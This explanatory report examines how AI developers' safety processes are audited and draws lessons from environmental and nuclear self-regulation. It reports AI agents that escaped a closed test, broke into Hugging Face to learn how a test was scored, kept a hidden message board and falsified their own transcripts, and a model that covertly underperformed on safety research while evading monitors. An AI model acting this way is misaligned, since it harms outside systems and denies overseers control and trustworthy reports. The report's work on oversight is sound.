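| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 59 | 5% | 22% |
| 119 | 0.2% | 5% |

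Random sampling suits routine decisions. If a company makes only 20 major releases a year, 5% of them is a single release, possibly the one that mattered most, so the auditor should check all 20. For routine decisions, it also makes sense to add suspicious cases to the random sample, such as decisions that staff made in a hurry or against advice. The auditor should report the two groups separately so that the added cases don't distort the estimated failure rate.

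An auditor who samples from a list of records can't find failures in records missing from that list. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But the scan had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

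The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Coverage was much better, but a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. An outside auditor could test this with little work by having people read a random sample of transcripts that Claude had cleared, along with some that the first pass never flagged.

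### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to important systems might tamper with them or with an organisation's decisions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

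Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims. Some are about what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Others are about what the models are inclined to do, and others are about whether monitoring and controls would limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic has since given METR. They therefore judged whether the company's reasoning and evidence were adequate, and did not audit its compliance. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR's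 changes in response to Anthropic's comments were minor and did not alter any conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

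If a model can't cause a catastrophe unnoticed, the risk is low even if its aims are bad and the monitoring is patchy. But this reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic already had a more capable unreleased model, which staff were using heavily. Its report also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only the public report would probably have concluded. The missing examples did not overturn the overall conclusion, which depended mostly on the model's limited capabilities. They would matter far more for a future model capable of serious damage, because much of the argument would then depend on monitoring.

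METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed the section on models automating research and development in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

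A headline saying METR agrees with Anthropic would be accurate in both cases but would leave out the more useful half of the opinion. A good opinion should separately address whether the conclusion is likely to be true and whether the company has shown it. METR also followed up on its May review with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and published the two together, so readers could see the problems the company was fixing.

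### Deeper access and heavier redaction

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published its misalignment review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. The first results came out on 5 November.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. In its August report, Anthropic had set its threshold for concern about automated research at a doubling of the pace of progress and said it had not reached it, though with less confidence than before. Months of internal data are much more useful than a well-written report for judging whether a developer has crossed such a threshold.

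According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In October METR had seen one document and published everything it wanted to, but in November it saw far more and had to leave out most of the best evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable, especially if faster AI research is itself the danger. But readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement much more, so it matters more whether METR is independent.

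### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to submit regular environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants and the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated the readings at some of the plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

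Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions were concentrated among the worst polluters. This is strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the two systems and measured pollution as well as paperwork, and few studies of process rules have done both.

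The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks were introduced together. It also took place under a regulator that could punish plants. Honest reports gave the regulator better information, and the plants with the most to fear from the regulator cut their pollution the most.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Central payment carries over most easily because it works with any number of firms. Developers could pay into a fund according to a fixed formula, and the fund's managers could choose and pay the auditors. For now, companies make their own arrangements. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is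 no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

Random assignment is harder. If three competent auditors serve six developers, each auditor will soon audit the same developers again, and both sides know it. An auditor may also need months to learn how a laboratory works, so a new draw every year would waste a lot of expertise. It might be better to assign auditors at random for a fixed term of several years, which neither side could end early. The auditor would then have little to gain from pleasing its client, even in a small market.

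Re-checks work well for some kinds of audit but not others. A second team can draw a new sample of release decisions and see whether it finds the same skipped steps, much as the team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney. But if two teams disagree about whether the risk from misalignment is low, neither was necessarily careless or dishonest. Publishing the evidence helps in these cases because other researchers can repeat the reasoning. Cotra argues that it also lets outsiders tell competent, tough evaluators from friendly ones. That would work only if the company lets the evaluator publish enough, so November's redactions are a real drawback.

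Social ties, as well as money, can threaten an auditor's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR because of such ties. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

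The last objection seems the most serious. METR has called a client's evidence "far from adequate", which is some reason to think its social ties haven't silenced it. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter its systems could lose that access by being too critical, even if it never takes a fee. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally won't help if the developer can still refuse access.

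A body outside management could at least choose the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already do this for the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Legislators could go further and license auditors.

A shortage of auditors will probably limit outside auditing for some years. An evaluator of frontier models needs to understand, for example, how a model might behave well only because it has recognised a test. Many people with this knowledge are current or former employees of the companies, and excluding them all would leave very few auditors. A workable rule might let former employees audit other developers immediately but bar them from auditing their old employer for several years. Teams could also include auditors from finance or aviation, who know how to check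 records, since a compliance audit requires much less knowledge of AI than a model evaluation does.

### Levels of assurance

A reader who sees that a company has "passed an external audit" can't tell whether the auditors spent a week with a document or a year inside the company. Several proposals are meant to show how thorough an audit was. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive ways to handle each part of a review, including who conducts it, what information the reviewers see and how much they disclose. A company could take a more ambitious approach to access and a minimalist one to disclosure, which is roughly what happened in METR's November assessment.

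*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) puts such choices on a single scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". It was published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage founded after working on policy at OpenAI. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

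METR's October review would rank near the bottom of any scale like this, because it relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. Employee-like access would rank higher, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that auditors would catch a company hiding something.

A single scale is easy to understand, and a customer or insurer could ask for a particular level in a contract. But the level describes only how thoroughly the auditors looked. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it doesn't show that the model is safe, and people used to star ratings could easily mistake "level 3" for a safety grade. An auditor can reduce that risk, at the expense of a less catchy label, by always publishing the level with what the auditors checked and found, as in "Level 2 audit of the 2026 release rule, three exceptions".

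## Checking whether AI developers follow their own processes

External auditors can ask a company for its records, but academics, campaigners and customers usually have only what the company chooses to publish. Several groups have used this published material to score developers against the promises those developers have made.

### From a promise to a score

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each.

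Some promises are easy to check. The companies had agreed to include AI systems in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, so a researcher can check whether each bounty's rules cover AI. The promise of "empowering trust and safety teams" takes more interpretation. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team and for documents showing that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

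Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole group settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that the companies weren't sure what they had promised either.

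The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These items scored worst:

| Item | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
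| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 or 2 |
| Adversarial testing that covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 |

The uncertain entry comes from an inconsistency in the paper. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights, the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments, as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for this commitment in the introduction and full marks in the detailed results.

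Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. The study therefore can't show how much of what the companies did was because of their promises.

### "Not done" and "not disclosed"

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence for an item. The average company had such evidence for 16 of the 30 items, so it could have kept anywhere from 53% to all of its promises, depending on how many of the other 14 it had carried out without adequate public evidence.

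Some of the points are doubtful too. Companies received credit for watermarking audio and images even if they made no models that produce either, so this commitment had the highest average, 92%. Without its four items, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 47%.

How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on the promise:

| Promise | Good evidence | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
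| Pay outsiders who report flaws in AI systems | Public rules and rewards | Probably not done, since a secret bounty attracts no reports |
| Report a model's limitations | A document about that model | Not done, because publishing is the promise |
| Run an insider threat programme | A general description, or an auditor's confirmation | Fairly little, since details could help a thief |
| Empower safety teams | A written power to delay a launch | Unclear, because the promise sets no standard |

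By this reasoning, the low average for bounties and other outside reporting (34%) is more damning than the even lower average for protecting model weights, because companies have a security reason to say little about those protections. But that reason doesn't fully excuse companies that published nothing, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all described some of their protections for weights.

The companies sometimes interpreted their commitments more loosely than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited that material under the public reporting commitment, but counted information sharing only if it went beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

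Arguments like these would be easier to settle if each company published its interpretation of every promise with the evidence for it. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments could require a public report within six months of signing. They also want promises tailored to each company, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that develops hardly any models to protect model weights.

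### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework by the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies joined later and that twelve companies had published policies.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies when the deadline passed. None scored above a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group listed Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not met every part of the promise. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, so their grades are now out of date.

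The other commitments the companies made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) are harder to check. One is to assign "sufficient resources" to governing their own safety work. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many people and how much computing power a company had assigned, and how much would be enough.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead scores the quality of developers' promises. It assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, so a company can challenge a particular judgement.

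Outsiders who score the quality of a company's framework also need to score whether the company follows it, because a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Publishing only compliance scores would give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to break.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest recent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators. It also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including these two:

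| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

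The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to give credit for, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

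The index also measures more than compliance. It includes whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now, which none of these companies had to promise. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, and they criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. A reader who thinks those changes were sensible might give higher grades on the same evidence.

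Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training. But it does not explain why the institute still had to urge Mistral to publish the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

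The nonprofit SaferAI also rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its assessment in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks part of its own rating, though its own panel set the grades. Agreement between the two ratings about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

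The institute gave OpenAI the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. The grade was published in July 2026, the same month OpenAI lost control of one of its tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software by running them as agents in closed environments. In many training runs and tests, it intends the agents to have no access to the internet or contact with one another. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving each other notes in a shared service for installing software, and some found a way to reach the internet through the same service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed both behaviours late that month.

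On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI explains in a longer technical report that staff traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the improvised message board, and that the people on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know the message board existed.

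Agents set up a new board the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

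Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Removing broken tasks beforehand might have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

Several safeguards could have prevented the break-in or cut it short:

| Safeguard | What happened |
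|---|---|
| Closed test environment | Agents got out through unknown flaws in the shared service |
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged messages through the same service |
| Filters, instructions and automatic review used in OpenAI's products | OpenAI did not apply them to the test |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI ran it on much of its other internal work, but not on these tests |
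| Security alerts | An alert came two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue |
| Escalation by staff | A team saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out its product safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. But this made the closed environment the main safeguard, and one shared service undermined both the barrier to the internet and the separation between agents. The invented risk register illustrated the same problem of controls that fail together.

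OpenAI does not say that anyone broke a written rule, and it required monitoring of such tests only afterwards. A compliance auditor who visited in June might therefore have found nothing wrong. But someone judging whether the rules were adequate could have asked why the tests with the fewest safeguards also had no monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual account activity in its research systems. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

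OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so they should do well on this case. A better test would be to run them on incidents their developers have never seen, such as those other companies have found.

In an independent investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and warn that those agents were often unreliable. They also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. An investigator who had only the agents' own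 records could therefore miss something important.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. They looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

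There is good independent evidence about the agents but very little about the staff. The most important questions for judging the company's process are why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the May warning did not reach the right leaders, and OpenAI's own account is the only public explanation of either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine how training contributed to such incidents and whether the developer's fixes would work. That would fill part of the gap, but investigators would also need to interview the people on call and read the instructions they had that night.

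### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some training and kept a significant number of research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also tightened the barriers around its test environments and now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

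OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is probably its most useful change. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false. In June, staff had let a test continue after confirming that its agents were using an unauthorised message board. The rule is also easy to audit, because an auditor could compare the times of the alert, the call and the pause for every severe case, and read the reasons whenever staff let the work continue.

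Other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI was developing a tool to shut down tests across the company and a scale for deciding which behaviour staff must escalate. Its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee have reviewed the work, but no outsider has reported whether the company finished it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a similar concern about outside testing in general. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless someone has a duty to fix the faults that testers find.

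OpenAI's process worked better with the long-running model, where the company recognised a warning and halted the internal rollout that July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's tests had missed the model's failures, which it then used to design new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

A single incident is also weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, even though California has since sued the company over it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Counting incidents has the same weakness as scoring companies on their published documents, because a company that searches its records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that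 never searches.

### When a model does the safety work

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. By OpenAI's figures, the model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The news site Transformer had reported in September that OpenAI doubted it could catch Astra underperforming in secret, and that one of the company's monitoring researchers suspected the model was already doing so on safety tasks.

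Insider threat programmes, reporting channels and staff training are all designed for work done by people. If a model writes a safety test badly on purpose, the company's records may still show that the test exists, ran on time and was signed off. A company could guard against this by regularly giving its models matched tasks described in different ways, and by having people redo a sample of the safety work from scratch.

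## What other industries show about self-regulation

AI companies' current processes are too new for researchers to tell whether they reduce harm. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and factories with certified management systems have used comparable processes for decades. In some of these industries, the government collected figures on pollution, accidents or breaches of the law, so researchers could compare firms that joined a programme with firms that stayed out.

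Voluntary programmes are hard to evaluate mainly because firms choose whether to join. A programme that attracts careful firms will look effective even if it does nothing, and a helpful one may look useless if it attracts firms in trouble. The researchers who tested auditors in Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning factories at random. Studies of voluntary programmes have to correct for it statistically, and their results depend a good deal on the method they use.

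### Responsible Care

During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The worst of several accidents in that decade, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded by creating Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One required the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed a self-assessment each year, but no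 outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so one pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

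Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each facility's or firm's fixed characteristics. But that estimate of the programme's effect depends only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm.

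The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would hide a real benefit. But non-members may also have improved for unrelated reasons.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried harder to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the reasons for joining. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates one of their methods with Dow Chemical. If Dow comes under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where local conditions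 have not changed. Any change at the Louisiana plant should therefore come from the programme.

By this reasoning, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. However, if Dow paid for a clean-up in New Jersey by postponing one in Louisiana, this method would wrongly count the extra pollution in Louisiana as an effect of Responsible Care.

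### How a voluntary programme could make things worse

King and Lenox had suggested that promising to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member can point to the codes as evidence that it took care. If outsiders can't tell which members follow the codes, a careless company gets the same protection as a careful one and has less reason to improve.

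Two other studies fit this explanation. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections than non-members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its own regulatory body. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation, whether or not it reduced pollution.

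Frontier AI developers, like companies in other industries, could benefit from joint commitments and certificates. If politicians and journalists become calmer after companies sign an accord, that shows only that the accord reassured them. A regulator should have evidence that certified companies cause less harm before inspecting them less often.

These findings don't prove that members were cynical, because the emissions studies recorded which companies belonged to Responsible Care but not what their staff did each day. A company that ignored the codes would look the same in the data as one that faithfully followed ineffective codes. The difference matters for AI companies too, because enforcement is the remedy when staff ignore a process, but a useless process needs to be replaced with a better one.

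### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Responsible Care also covered workplace safety, where the results are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that the programme reduced accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital by 69%, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants that members owned.

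That figure should be treated with caution, because members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after a statistical correction for which firms chose to join. The corrected figures imply that without the programme, members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate among non-members. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but how many is very uncertain.

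Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to what companies stood to gain. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying more attention to safety. Workers also want safe plants, so they have reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might see no financial return.

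The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer's own process is most likely to work against harms to the developer itself. A company has strong commercial reasons to prevent theft of its models and to stop agents from damaging its research systems. It has weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls mostly on strangers, such as an attack that a user plans with the model's help. For a catastrophe, the incentive is too small even if courts make the company pay, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

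The findings are also a reason not to use one kind of harm as a measure of another. If fewer agents escape from a laboratory's tests, the laboratory has not necessarily become better at preventing terrorists from misusing its models.

### Adding outside certification

King and Lenox thought that outside verification might let Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The trade association required members to get outside certification from 2005, so researchers could compare members, before and after the change, with chemical plants that had never joined.

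Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare even at chemical plants, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Responsible Care may also have prevented the most easily avoided accidents before certification began.

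What the auditors checked may explain these results. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, certification showed that a company's headquarters and facilities conformed to one of two management system specifications. A plant could have a well-organized system for managing its emissions and still emit as much as before. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors measured the pollution itself.

Experience in other industries suggests that certificates alone are unlikely to make AI safer, because ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also cover only the management system.

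### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, has a better record. To get certified, a facility reviews its environmental practices, writes and carries out a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems. The first certificate could cost a facility $25,000 to more than $100,000.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 were certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of clean air law, controlling for its earlier compliance record and other factors that might have led it to seek certification. They estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

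The averages they report are much closer together. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in breach and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. As with the accident study, most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical correction. Some facilities may also have received their certificates partway through the two years, so some of the compliance attributed to certification may have come before it. But Potoski and Prakash got similar results from several other statistical models. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* by Prakash and Potoski, reports that on average certified facilities also pollute less.

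Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons why the standard might work. Some companies break the law because nobody there knows what it requires or notices a fault in time, and a management system helps prevent this. Others break it on purpose, and an outside audit makes this harder to hide. Frontier laboratories also have problems of the first kind. For example, a better system for passing on warnings might have helped OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

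A management system may work best when someone outside the company sets the target. Clean air law set requirements for these facilities, and inspectors checked compliance, whereas Responsible Care let companies choose their own targets for reducing pollution. This would help explain why similar systems had such different results, although the studies also covered different plants and measured different outcomes.

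The law also seems to have encouraged facilities to seek ISO 14001 certification. Facilities were more likely to join if they received more inspections or were in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollution. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory rules were weaker.

The effect of certification under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is hard to separate from the traits of the companies that get certified. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some that had adopted the standard and similar ones that had not. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. The standard may have improved their management or won them customers, but companies with good prospects may also be more likely to get certified. Matching companies on size and industry can't fully rule this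 out.

The difference in survival also complicates comparisons of pay or workplace safety, because companies that closed drop out of the data. If badly run companies without certificates tend to close, the uncertified companies left for comparison will be better run on average, and the standard's benefits could look smaller than they are.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess one another's plants. Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

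King and Lenox draw on Rees's work to explain why self-regulation might have worked better in the nuclear industry than under Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival. An accident at one plant could also turn the public and the government against all the operators.

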